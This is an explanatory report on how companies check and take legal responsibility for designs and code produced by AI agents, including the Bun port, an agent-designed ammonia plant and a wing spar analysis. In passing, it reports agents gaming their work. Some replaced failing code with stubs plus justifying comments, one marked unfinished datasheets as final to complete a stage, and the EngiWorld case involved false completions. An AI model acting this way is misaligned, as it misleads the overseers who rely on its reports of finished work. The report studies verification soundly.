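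Sumner spent much of his time on the process. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, tried them on three files, and then watched the agents' output for recurring faults. When some functions would not compile, agents replaced them with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify the workarounds. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. He also read much of the code alongside the original and checked that the reviewers were catching differences.

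The port introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has fixed. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust omits from release builds, so the feature worked for developers but failed for some users. In another, an agent used a placeholder value of 64 where the original had 2,048 or more, with a comment that a later phase would replace it. The placeholder stayed, which cut the limit on the number of long file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects exceeded that limit. The AI reviewers and the tests missed both faults, although a simple search for leftover placeholders might have found the second.

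Users probably still gained overall, since the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one, by Sumner's count. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since June 17, 2026, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own copy. Prisma, a database company, put the new version into production after testing it against faults that had caused the company problems in the old one.

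The count of 19 regressions is a minimum, because it includes only faults that somebody noticed and traced to the port. The release notes for a later version, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), list 202 fixed issues from September without separating those the port caused from older ones.

A port is also an unusually favourable case, because the old program shows what the new one should do. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) makes this point and adds that agents tend to miss the old system's hidden behaviour. The closest equivalent in product design would be changing a proven bracket from steel to aluminium, with the old test rig and years of warranty records available. A company designing its first bracket has neither, and if 19 faults reached its customers, it could not fix them with a software update.

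### Rewrites in smaller steps

GitHub rewrote the software behind its Copilot agent more gradually. Agents wrote most of the more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work was split into 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review. The average pull request therefore had about 6,250 lines, which would take about 16 hours to read at 400 lines an hour. Toub's teammates reviewed the work, but *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) points out that no person read all of it.

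According to Engineer's Codex, Toub drove most of this project and spent about three weeks of his own time on it. The team replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases as it went, so users could expose a fault in one component before the agents had rewritten the rest. A bracket maker could also introduce a new hinge before a new arm, but would have to wait months for the first complaints.

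Smaller steps do not help much if the reviewer cannot judge the work. Danjou's *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust* describes porting a command-line tool in more than forty pull requests, which took a month of review. Danjou can roughly follow Rust code but cannot write it, so he relies heavily on the old program's behaviour and tests. This may be enough for a tool that already worked in another language, but it would be a poor way to review the design of a new pressure vessel.

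### What engineers report about checking and skill

Surveys of engineers mostly measure opinions. Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025) surveyed software practitioners in 38 countries for *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*. The practitioners reported faster work and better quality, but most of their organizations had no objective measures of either. People can also feel faster because the tedious part of their work is gone, even if a colleague now spends the saved time on review.

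*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) questioned engineers twice. Their ratings showed a shift from writing code to verifying it, although their written or spoken accounts suggested a smaller change. If this shift continues, engineers will get less practice at the work they have to judge. Bainbridge had the same worry about the operators of automated plants.

Agarwal and colleagues found the same concern in a sample of 3,100 articles and forum threads about code review. They used these texts to build a theory that shallow review saves time at first but weakens the skill that later reviews need. The theory summarizes what practitioners believe. Measuring the loss of skill would require testing the same engineers over years, and no such study of engineers who use design agents seems to exist.

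Evidence from hardware engineers is sparse. *Controlling Context* (2025) reports on interviews about using generative AI in chip design and other precise work. The engineers were not very worried about inaccurate output, because their usual checks regularly catch errors. According to the study, verification and validation take more than half of the development effort in chip design. Trusting these checks is reasonable when AI writes a small piece of a circuit. It becomes riskier when an AI agent also writes the tests, or when the tests leave out a latent requirement.

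No comparable study seems to have measured how much practising mechanical engineers trust AI-made designs or how long they spend checking them. The nearest evidence is *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), which compared students' answers before and after a semester. The number of answers that described solving a problem again to check the AI rose from 25 to 30, while the number that described minimal or conditional checking rose from 5 to 12. Answers that reported no AI use fell from 15 to 3, so some of the students who checked less thoroughly may have been new users rather than students who had become careless.

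Companies still report human sign-off where a mistake would be expensive, such as on simulation set-ups at Ansys's customers and crucial approvals at Synopsys's customers. The .NET runtime requires measurements before anyone can merge a change meant to make it faster. At Bun, an automatic tester sends faults to Claude, which proposes corrections for people to review. Apart from Toub's estimate of 30 to 60 minutes, these reports give no sign-off times, so they are little help to a company deciding how many reviewers to hire.

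### Recalls and accidents

As of December 2026, no public report seems to trace a recall or an accident to a product that an AI system designed with high autonomy. This is only weak evidence that such products are safe, because very few have reached customers. The redesigned stent and the wind turbine foundation, for example, need further tests or detailed design. Some faults, such as a crack that grows each time somebody swings the bracket's arm, also take years to appear.

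Even if an AI-made design had failed, the public might not know. A recall notice usually describes the defect and the remedy, and need not include what software chose the thickness of a plate. An investigator would have to ask for the design files, and the company would have little reason to volunteer that an agent had produced them. The drawing might list the engineer who approved it as its designer.

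The absence of recalls also proves little when the number of products is small. Suppose companies had sold 100 different AI-designed products, each with an independent 3% chance of needing a recall. The chance of seeing no recalls would still be about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰). Zero recalls would therefore rule out only rates above about 3%, and only if people had used every product long enough for its faults to appear. There seems to be no public count of AI-designed products on sale, so nobody can yet do this calculation with real numbers.

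Most of the known faults, such as the wrong tolerances in OpenAI's voice-controlled device, were found before sale. Manufacturers could collect better evidence by recording whether a person or an agent chose each part's dimensions, then comparing warranty claims for similar parts. They would again have to account for engineers giving the agent the easier parts.

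## Tests of automated checks and acceptance rules

A company whose agents draft an entire factory cannot read all their work, just as Sumner could not read the whole Bun port. It needs to set acceptance rules in advance for which parts it may use without reading them. The rules that take the fewest resources to apply rely on deterministic checks, which are programs that always give the same result when testing whether a given design meets a precise requirement. Schweidtmann measured how much such checks catch in a chemical plant that agents had designed.

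### An ammonia plant for $224

The plant turns natural gas into 1,500 tonnes of ammonia a day. Schweidtmann set the task, and agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 produced a process simulation, 14 sheets of piping diagrams, 52 equipment datasheets, a 3D layout, a cost estimate and a hazard study. The main stage took about 27 hours. Calls to the model cost $224 across all the design sessions, excluding human work and the session that coordinated the others.

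The package is preliminary. Three of the eight relief valves, which release gas before a vessel bursts, still lacked a required capacity. No hazard team had met, and no independent engineer had reviewed the design. The $224 therefore covers a first draft, and a company would still have to pay for the review.

Agents reviewed the work, but they used the same model as the design agents. The reviewers recorded 93 findings and sent work back 13 times. Some findings were serious engineering errors, such as using heat-transfer values for gases near atmospheric pressure in a part of the plant that runs at 150 bar. Eight times, a design agent followed Schweidtmann's instruction to stop and report an obstacle instead of weakening a requirement. However, a reviewer agent noticed that one agent had marked unfinished datasheets as final so that they would count towards completing a stage.

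The platform also has 466 rules, each with its own check. For example, one check compares a pipe's diameter in the pipe list with its diameter on the diagram, and reports the file and line if they differ. The checks reported no errors and 268 warnings for the finished package.

### Faults that the checks found and missed

Schweidtmann then planted one fault at a time in copies of the design and counted a fault as identified only if a check flagged the incorrect condition itself.

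| Planted faults | Number | Identified |
|---|---|---|
| Written with knowledge of the rules | 19 | 19 |
| Written by an agent that had not seen the rules | 12 | 4 |
| Implausible values that contradicted no rule | 4 | 0 |

The first row shows only that the checks work as intended. The second row is a better guide to how they would handle an agent's real mistakes, because nobody selects those to match the rules. The checks caught a mistyped valve label, one vessel standing on top of another, a manually edited risk rating, and an emergency trip that shared a sensor with the control loop it was meant to back up. The platform reported the shared sensor only as information, so that fault would not have blocked the change.

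The checks missed a relief valve set to open above its vessel's design pressure. They also missed the use of plain carbon steel for a drum at −33 °C, where it can become brittle, and a delivery temperature above the product's boiling point. These errors are more dangerous than a mistyped label, but the checks could not find them because no rule compared values with physical facts or with other documents.

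For five of the eight missed faults, the checks did report that a file had changed or a result was out of date. This would help an engineer reviewing a small revision of an approved plant, but would be little help with a first draft, in which every file is new.

With only 12 faults, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 10% and 65%. The agent that wrote the faults also used the same model as the designers, so they may not include mistakes that this model would never generate. Writing them cost only $1.66 in model use, so a company could afford to repeat the test with new faults whenever it changes its rules, preferably with some written by engineers.

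The design contained one inconsistency before anyone planted a fault. The main furnace's datasheet listed its heat output as 68,616 kilowatts, while the process calculation gave 69,829. The difference is under 2%, but no rule compared the two numbers, so a much larger difference would also have gone unreported.

### A bigger plant on paper

The clearest failure came when Schweidtmann raised the plant's capacity by 20%. He first changed only the required capacity and the incoming flows, then ran the checks once. A separate agent had listed 161 files that it expected the change to affect, but the checks pointed to only five of them because they stopped at the first serious problem, an imbalance between the flows into and out of the equipment. One run can therefore show an engineer where to start, but not how much work remains.

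Next, he asked an agent to carry the change through the whole project. The agent updated 128 of the 161 files and produced a balanced simulation of a plant making 1,799 tonnes a day. This took 49 minutes and cost $8.55. The checks then reported no errors and 252 warnings, 16 fewer than for the original plant.

Yet the pipes and vessels were still their old sizes. When 20% more gas flows through the same pipe at the same pressure and temperature, it moves 20% faster, and the pressure lost to friction rises by roughly 44% (1.2²). A pipe would have to be about 10% wider (√1.2 ≈ 1.10) to restore the old speed. The agent estimated that the gas in 36 pipes exceeded its design speed. The checks reported no errors because no rule compared the flow in a pipe with the pipe's size.

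The mistake also made the cost of ammonia from the larger plant look too low. The estimate fell from €688 to €674 per tonne, partly because it still included vessels and columns sized for the smaller plant. A manager who saw only this figure and the clean check results could have approved an unfinished design.

The agent reported problems that the check results did not show. It listed the equipment that needed resizing and wrote that it would not trust its own cost figures. The false completions in *EngiWorld* showed that an agent's report is a poor reason to accept a design, but the problems it reports can be a good reason to reject one. A company could therefore block acceptance until somebody has dealt with any doubt the agent reports.

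Schweidtmann had told the agent that its budget was tight, so another run might have resized more. A new rule that compares flows with pipe sizes would also catch this error. The rule would need little code, but somebody has to notice that it is missing.

### What a formal rule can leave out

Even a check with no programming mistakes can pass a bad design, because part of the requirement may get lost when somebody turns it into a rule that a program can test. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, explains how this happens in computer-controlled systems. A requirement R describes what people want in the world, for example that a lift stops level with the floor. A specification S describes only what the controller does with its sensors and switches. S achieves R only together with true facts E about the lift and its surroundings:

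E, S ⊢ R,

which means that R follows from E and S together.

In Jackson's example, a sensor turns on when a rising lift is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the controller switches off the motor. The lift rises another 8 inches and stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If the brake wears and the lift rises another 12 inches instead, it stops 3.75 inches above the floor, and people trip as they step out. A check of S still passes, because the controller switches off the motor at the right moment. The check does not test the fact about the brake in E, which is no longer true.

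Zave, who co-wrote *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* with Jackson the same year, similarly says in a summary of the paper that requirements are entirely about the environment. In the ammonia plant, the environment includes the speed of the gas and how steel behaves in the cold, and a check that only compares documents with each other cannot test either.

Tan distinguishes between a rule that doesn't capture the requirement and a program that doesn't implement the rule correctly. A mathematical proof can sometimes rule out the second problem but usually not the first, because most requirements are in ordinary language and somebody has to judge what they mean. Approving a rule records that judgement, which may still be wrong.

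People who cannot read every design should therefore spend some of their time reading the rules. An hour spent on a rule can improve every later design it applies to, rather than just one bracket. Mistakes in rules are also more harmful, and Schweidtmann warns that an error in a shared rule could spread to many designs at once.

### Choosing how to accept each task

Even good rules cover only part of a project. Tan proposes splitting the work into units, each small enough for a single form of acceptance, and deciding in advance what happens when the evidence is insufficient.

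| Form of acceptance | Who or what decides | Example of what happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check | A program tests the AI's output against an approved rule | The AI tries again, or an engineer does the task |
| Calibrated statistical rule | A program accepts outputs that score above a tested threshold | An engineer reviews the output |
| Human judgement | A named person accepts an AI draft, or decides with AI advice | The person revises or rejects the draft |
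| Established tool | A program that engineers have already validated does the work without AI | The work stops |
| No AI | People do the work as before | The usual process applies |

The choice follows a fixed order. If an established tool already does the job and AI would add nothing worthwhile, the company keeps the tool. If AI cannot help or the company does not permit it, people do the work. If AI may only advise, a person decides. If an AI's output may become the result, the company checks it with a deterministic check if it has one, a calibrated statistical rule if it does not, and a person if it has neither.

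The check must already exist, with evidence that it works. When Tan applied the framework to the records of an earlier analysis of an aircraft part, none of the 22 items examined met all the conditions. The records had presented some checks as formal or statistical verification, but the surviving evidence showed only undocumented human judgement. Companies that audit their own AI projects may well find the same problem.

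Tan also derives when an automated check improves on the process it replaces. Let a be the share of AI outputs that the check accepts, and q the error rate of the old process on those same tasks. Let η be the share of accepted outputs that break the rule, and γ the share that satisfy the rule but not the requirement. If the rejected tasks turn out as well as they did before, then

improvement ≥ a × (q − η − γ).

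Suppose the check accepts 80% of outputs, engineers used to get 5% of those tasks wrong, 1% of the accepted outputs break the rule, and 2% (γ) satisfy the rule but not the requirement. The company then gets at least 1.6 more correct results per 100 tasks (0.8 × 2%). But the check may accept mostly easy tasks. If engineers got only 2% of those wrong, the new process would be no better than the old one and possibly worse. γ is the hardest number to find because it measures errors that the rule leaves out. Most of the faults that Schweidtmann's checks missed were of this kind.

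### The wing spar

Tan tried the framework on a 2.4-metre segment of an aluminium wing spar, the beam that carries load along an aircraft's wing. The structural analysis had 17 units. Established tools handled six, such as dividing the spar into finite elements and running the simulation. Tan made the judgement in another six with advice from AI, and accepted or rejected AI drafts in four more. A deterministic check controlled the remaining unit, writing the program that creates the CAD model. No unit used a statistical rule, because Tan was analysing only one spar.

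Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the program in 40 seconds without seeing the code that would check it. That code measured the resulting shape in 23 ways, mostly to within a thousandth of a millimetre, and the first attempt passed all 23. If three attempts had failed, an engineer's program would have had to pass the same checks.

Tan had tested this check by altering a correct model in 15 ways, for example by moving a hole one millimetre or leaving out a stiffener, and the checking program rejected all 15 altered models. This is much better evidence than the audit of *EngiWorld*, in which the faulty submissions contained no designs. But the check covers only the spar's shape, so Tan judged separately whether that shape suited the analysis.

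The more interesting result came from the stress simulation. A finite-element result depends partly on how finely the engineer divides the part, so engineers refine the mesh until the result stops changing much. Tan had fixed a limit for this change before the run:

change = |fine result − medium result| / |fine result|.

| Quantity | Medium mesh | Fine mesh | Change | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
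| Stress in the flanges, away from the clamped end | 182.6 MPa | 246.5 MPa | 25.9% | 5% |
| Stress in the stiffeners | 98.4 MPa | 117.8 MPa | 16.4% | 5% |
| Stress in the web | 177.5 MPa | 183.9 MPa | 3.5% | 5% |
| Buckling factor | 4.840 | 4.835 | 0.1% | 1% |

The flanges, the wide strips at the top and bottom of the spar, would bend permanently at 469 MPa. The calculated stress was well below that, at 246.5 MPa, but it was still rising as the mesh became finer. If each further refinement added another 64 MPa, four more would take it past 469 MPa. The program that applied the criteria therefore did not accept the stress results and referred them to Tan. It accepted the buckling result, which had settled well above the required factor of 1.5.

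The flange figures leave out the area next to the clamped end, because Tan had expected an unreliable peak there and excluded the area from the rule. Stress there reached 340.2 MPa on the fine mesh. Elsewhere in the flanges, stress was highest at a corner of the free end, where the model applied the load through a rigid connection. Tan had not expected this peak. After recording the verdicts, Tan measured the flange stress away from both ends, where it changed by only 0.2%. The flanges are therefore probably fine between the ends, but Tan did not change the verdict.

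This strictness seems right to me in general, because people who can exclude an awkward area after seeing the results can make almost any design pass. They should instead write a better rule and run the analysis again. But here the rule only ensured that an engineer saw the question, which was probably the hardest in the analysis. It didn't save Tan any work on it.

The demonstration has other limits. Tan wrote the framework, approved the criteria and made every human judgement. AI had proposed the spar's original dimensions and drafted the acceptance criteria, so a mistake in either that Tan overlooked could have passed all 23 checks. Tan also ran the analysis only once, and one accepted program does not show how often Claude would succeed. Nobody built the spar, and Tan does not claim that the method saves time.

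Sound units do not guarantee a sound project. For example, if the load is wrong, a correct simulation and a correct stress check will both use the wrong value. Tan leaves the study of how errors pass between units to future work.

### How many trials a statistical rule needs

When no program can judge each design, experts can still judge a sample. The company can use their judgments to estimate how often its acceptance rule lets an error through.

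Suppose experts examine 300 accepted designs and find no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 1%, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For n trials without a failure, the limit is

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is rounded from 2.996, the natural logarithm of 20. Lijo's figure of 352 checked drafts for an error rate of 0.85% follows from the same formula.

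| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | about 3 million |

This method fails for very rare errors because experts can't examine the three million brackets required in the last row. If they find one error in 300 designs, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and the company would need to check about 470 designs in total, with no more than one error, to get back to 1%.

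The trials must also resemble future work. Tan requires a defined type of task that keeps recurring, a fixed version of the AI system, trustworthy expert judgements, and monitoring for changes. The company cannot choose the threshold that looks best on the 300 designs and then apply the formula to the same designs, because some may have passed by luck.

A rule must also accept a reasonable share of the work, because one that rejects everything lets no errors through but is useless. If the rule accepts 60%, the company needs about 500 designs to get 300 accepted ones. Judging those 300 at 45 minutes each would take 225 hours. The company must recalibrate the rule whenever it switches to a new model, even if the new model is better on average.

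A company that designs 20 brackets a year would need at least 15 years to collect 300, and it would have replaced the agent many times by then. The method suits frequent, similar tasks much better, such as Tan's example of AI-written summaries of standard inspection records. The automated reviewer of the wind turbine foundation, which had one outside test, fell far short of these conditions.

### Physical tests

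A physical test can reveal facts that the designers got wrong or forgot, because the behavior of a real wall or weld does not depend on what anyone assumed in the simulation. It is therefore the most direct check on Jackson's E, the assumptions about the environment.

For finding design errors, the choice of loads matters much more than the number of samples. Every copy has the same error, so one sample can be enough to find it. The tall, thin arm that passed its simulation would bend permanently the first time a technician pushed it sideways with 50 newtons. If the technician only hung a television from each arm, 300 copies would all pass.

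Testing a large sample helps find defects that affect only some copies of a design. If one bracket in 500 has a bad weld, a sample of 300 has only a 45% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.998³⁰⁰). But even a thousand perfect copies of one design would not show that the agent designs good brackets in general.

Engineers can learn more from each sample by loading it until it breaks. A television and a child together weigh about 540 newtons. If ten brackets all hold that weight, then by the formula, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%. If the ten brackets break at an average of 1,500 newtons, with a standard deviation of 100, then 540 newtons is far below the normal range of breaking loads. This conclusion assumes that other brackets vary in a similar way, so it does not apply to a bracket with a missing weld.

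The price of testing depends mostly on the product. A simple rig could simulate ten years of use, at five times a day, by swinging the bracket's arm 18,250 times, which would take about 25 hours at five seconds per swing. A fault in an advanced chip can mean paying for new masks. For wind turbine foundations, engineers test scale models, materials and individual joints instead of building several foundations to see which one breaks, then rely on calculation to connect the results.

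A test result also applies only to the version that engineers tested. For example, the more detailed simulation of the stent examined an earlier design, not the one with the largest improvement. Agents make this problem worse because they can produce a new version in minutes. Schweidtmann's platform helps by storing a digital fingerprint of the inputs to many calculated results and marking a result as out of date when its inputs change. After one such change, a 72-second simulation brought everything up to date. A physical test would take much longer to repeat, so it makes sense to finish the automated checks and freeze the design before physical testing.

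### Formal proof

A formal proof shows that a design has a property in every case that a mathematical model covers. Proofs are most valuable when there are too many cases to test. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion pairs per second would take about 585 years. A proof can cover all of them, unlike the test programs that Verkor's agent ran on its processor.

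Jackson's distinction explains why formal proof suits digital circuits better than mechanical brackets. Engineers build computers to behave like a formal system, so that each instruction has one exact meaning. The physical world has no exact description, and general statements about it can have unlimited exceptions.

Proof can still help with part of a mechanical design. The pull on the television bracket's upper bolts is proportional to both the mass on the arm and its distance from the wall. If the mass is at most 30 kg and the distance at most 0.4 m, the pull cannot exceed about 590 newtons. This proof covers every position of the arm, including the extended one that an agent might forget to simulate. But it relies on the assumption that nothing else hangs on the arm. If a child hangs on it, the bolts may come out of the wall even though the proof contains no error.

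A company can rely on a proof without trusting its author if a separate program can check it. Tan notes that some solvers can produce a certificate of their answer for such a program to check. An agent could therefore search for the proof while people focus on whether it proves the statement they need. Finding a proof can take impractically long for a large design, so engineers often prove properties of individual blocks and then need another argument that the blocks work together.

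### What the checks cost

Running an automated check usually costs very little. Berger and colleagues had agents design load-bearing parts and tested them with a finite-element simulation. One round of design and simulation took about 29 seconds on average and cost between $0.02 and $0.20 in model use. With the simulation results, 59% of the parts had a suitable safety factor, compared with 22% when the agents could judge only the appearance of their designs. Most of the unsuitable parts designed without simulation were stronger than necessary, so the check probably did more to save material than to prevent accidents. The models tested are several generations old, and newer ones may depend less on the feedback.

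People have to write the rules, test them with planted faults and decide the cases the rules leave open. Neither Schweidtmann nor Tan measured whether this work takes less time than ordinary engineering.

| Check | Main cost | When the company has to pay again |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check | Writing and testing the rule | When the requirement changes |
| Statistical rule | Expert judgement of hundreds of cases | When the AI model or type of task changes |
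| Physical test | Samples, equipment and waiting time | When the design changes |
| Formal proof | Stating the property and finding the proof | When the design or the property changes |
| Human judgement | Expert time | For every design |

Whether a deterministic check is worth writing depends largely on how often the company will use it. If a rule takes an engineer eight hours to write and test, and saves 15 minutes of review per design, the company recovers the time after 32 designs. A company with 500 versions of a bracket should write the rule, while one that makes a single bracket should probably have an engineer measure it.

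## Standards, law and responsibility for AI-made designs

Legislators and standards committees wrote most of the relevant rules without design agents in mind, so the rules affect agents indirectly, through what they require of tools, products and the people who approve them. A company that makes coat hooks can decide for itself how carefully to check an agent's work, while one that makes flight computers has to satisfy an aviation authority. Either company may have to pay compensation if its product injures someone.

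### When a tool needs its own evidence

A fault in the software that an engineer uses can cause a fault in the product. For example, a faulty compiler, which translates program code into machine instructions, can put an error into a correct program. Aviation companies deal with this through tool qualification, collecting evidence that a tool is reliable enough for a particular job. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, determines which tools need qualification, and DO-330 sets out how to do it. According to LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, the aim is to have as much confidence in the tool as in the processes it replaces.

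The two standards are not compulsory. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts them in *AC 20-115D* as one way to comply with its rules, but a company that chooses this way must follow it fully. The European guidance in EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* is largely the same.

The amount of evidence required depends on what an error in the tool could cause and how dangerous a software failure would be. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic systems that protect people, such as emergency shutdown systems, classifies tools similarly.

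| What an error in the tool could do | Example | Aviation level | IEC 61508 class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the product | An agent that writes control code | TQL-1 to TQL-4 | T3 |
| Miss an error after engineers have dropped other checks because of the tool | A code checker that replaces some reviews | TQL-4 or TQL-5 | T2 |
| Miss an error while the other checks continue | A test program | TQL-5 | T2 |
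| Neither | A text editor | none | T1 |

In the scheme that the toolmaker Rapita Systems lists, a tool that writes the most critical software must meet tool qualification level 1 (TQL-1), which requires the most evidence, while a tool that only checks such software must meet TQL-4 or TQL-5.

The informational paper *FTP 1055 Rev 3* explains that a tool that writes software needs no qualification if engineers verify its output independently of the tool. Similarly, under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, engineers judge whether an error in the tool could violate a safety requirement and how confident they are that somebody would prevent or detect it. If they are highly confident, the tool needs no qualification, however serious its errors could be.

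For a design agent, it therefore makes sense to focus effort on the checks. The code that measured Tan's wing spar in 23 ways is short and gives the same result every time it checks the same design, so engineers can test it thoroughly, which nobody can do for a large language model.

The exemption is weak because it depends on whether engineers verify the output, not on how many errors they find. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers fixed only 39% of the defects in an agent's code. Verification of airborne software is much more thorough, with tests for every requirement. But if the agent also writes those tests, they are not independent of it.

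DO-330 concerns software tools, although the toolmaker AdaCore notes that companies can use it independently of DO-178C. For a bracket or a spar, engineers also have to show that the simulation suits its purpose. Tan cites ASME V&V 10, a separate standard for this, and warns that using an established program does not by itself show that the simulation is suitable.

### An agent that gives different answers

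Qualifying the agent itself would be difficult. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, allowed companies to qualify only deterministic tools. A compiler with a bug makes the same mistake every time it translates the same code, so users can avoid the bug once someone has found it. An agent, however, might misread the load on a bracket in one run and get it right when an engineer tries to reproduce the error. If it misreads the load in 2% of runs, there is a 36% chance that 50 test runs will all be correct (0.98⁵⁰).

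Forcing the agent to give the same answer every time would not help much. Tan points out that repeatable results are not necessarily valid, and an agent could assume a folded arm in every run. Under ISO 26262, a company can cite successful past use of a tool, but only for the version it used. AI developers release new models so often that a company would have to keep starting again.

Variation in an AI agent's output matters less once the design is finished. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the difficulties of building AI into a product, such as a vision system that encounters conditions missing from its training data. By contrast, an agent that designs an emergency shutdown circuit has no part in operating it. Engineers can freeze the design and test the circuit like any other, as long as nobody has the agent regenerate the design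 afterwards.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, treats AI that helps to develop a safety function separately from AI that runs inside one. As a technical report, it describes risks and methods but sets no requirements that a company could certify against. A follow-up project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements.

Functional safety also offers some protection against missing requirements. In the process the National Academies describe, engineers identify hazards and assess their risks before they write the safety requirements. For the television bracket, engineers should consider at this stage that a child might hang on the arm.

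### Who pays when a product injures someone

The EU's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that companies place on the market after December 8, 2026. A correction in May 2026 clarified this date. Products placed on the market earlier remain under the 1985 directive.

An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The manufacturer is liable, and this includes a company that "has a product designed or manufactured". A company that sells brackets therefore cannot escape liability by showing that an AI agent designed them or that an engineer reviewed them carefully.

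A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which could well include a child pulling on the bracket's arm. The bracket could therefore meet all four of its written requirements and still be defective. In effect, the company is legally responsible for some latent requirements even if nobody wrote them down.

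The company has a defence if it can prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so the company could not rely on the fact that the agent had produced more files than its staff could read. Any engineer could have calculated the load on the extended arm. The defence might apply to an unusual alloy that fails in a way unknown to science. Countries may restrict or exclude the defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

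The rules also help claimants who cannot work out what went wrong. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. A claimant may need them when an AI-made design contains hundreds of unexplained values.

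Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive, and it excludes damage to the product itself and to property used only for professional purposes. If an ammonia plant damages its own equipment, the owner has to rely on contracts and other laws. Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A bracket that breaks from metal fatigue in its twelfth year would therefore fall outside these rules.

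The liability of the agent's developer is less clear. The directive treats software as a product, and DataGuidance (2024) notes that the directive's recitals treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers. But the agent does not become part of the bracket, so its developer is probably not liable as the maker of a component. An injured person could instead argue that the agent was itself a defective product and caused the injury. Courts will have to decide when that argument succeeds.

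The position is clearer for a company that sells designs for customers to make themselves, because the directive also counts a digital manufacturing file as a product if it contains the information a machine needs to make an object. A company that sells an agent's files for 3D-printed brackets can therefore be liable even if it never makes a bracket. In either case, the company may agree with the AI developer on how to share the cost, but their contract cannot reduce what the injured person receives.

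Some EU countries have not yet passed the national laws needed to implement the new Product Liability Directive. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer 2026. Germany published its act on October 27 (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026). Ireland had not published a draft five days before the deadline (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026).

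### Safety rules before sale

Safety law is supposed to prevent the injuries that lead to product liability claims. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation has applied since December 2024 to most consumer goods without more specific rules, such as the television bracket. It requires manufacturers to sell only safe products, analyse the risks and keep technical documentation for ten years. These duties are the same whether a person or an agent chose the dimensions.

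In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, while others ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Design agents could make the first test easier for claimants to meet, because an expert could use one to generate safer alternatives cheaply. Under the EU directive, by contrast, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

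American rules for medical devices come closer to regulating the agent itself. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to validate software used in their quality systems. A company that used an agent for a stent's formal design records would therefore probably have to test the stent and also show that the agent was suitable for that use.

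The United Kingdom may follow the EU in treating AI systems as products. Its Law Commission proposed this in October 2026, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), and expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

### Whether the AI Act covers design agents

The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. An AI system in a regulated product, such as a lift, is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product must undergo an outside assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines a safety component as a component of a product or an AI system that either has a safety function or could endanger people or property if it fails.

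A design agent usually falls outside the definition of an AI safety component. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), such a component is, or is intended to be, part of the product. An agent that designs a lift's brake, for example, is not part of the lift. This conclusion is an inference from the definition, since the draft does not mention design tools.

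Under the amended Act, an AI system must be a component to count as a safety component, even if its failure "would endanger health and safety". The paragraph containing that phrase limits an exception for systems that only improve things like convenience or efficiency. An agent that sizes a relief valve therefore does not qualify just because its mistakes could endanger people. The examples in the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* are all systems that work while the product is in use, such as one that stops a robot when a person comes near.

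The Act's separate category for critical infrastructure probably does not cover design agents either. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that the category covers AI that directly protects infrastructure during its management and operation. An agent that designs a substation does not do this. A more likely exception is design software that is itself a regulated product, which might include a program that plans implants for individual patients.

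As a result, an AI system that stops a robot can face strict duties, while an agent that designs the robot's protective fence does not, even though an error in its design would affect every fence built from it. This is defensible if somebody checks the finished fence properly. According to the draft guidelines, manufacturers may assess simple, low-risk products themselves, but an outside body has to examine the design of some others. An outside examination is more like the wind foundation's Approval in Principle than an engineer's signature on her own company's work.

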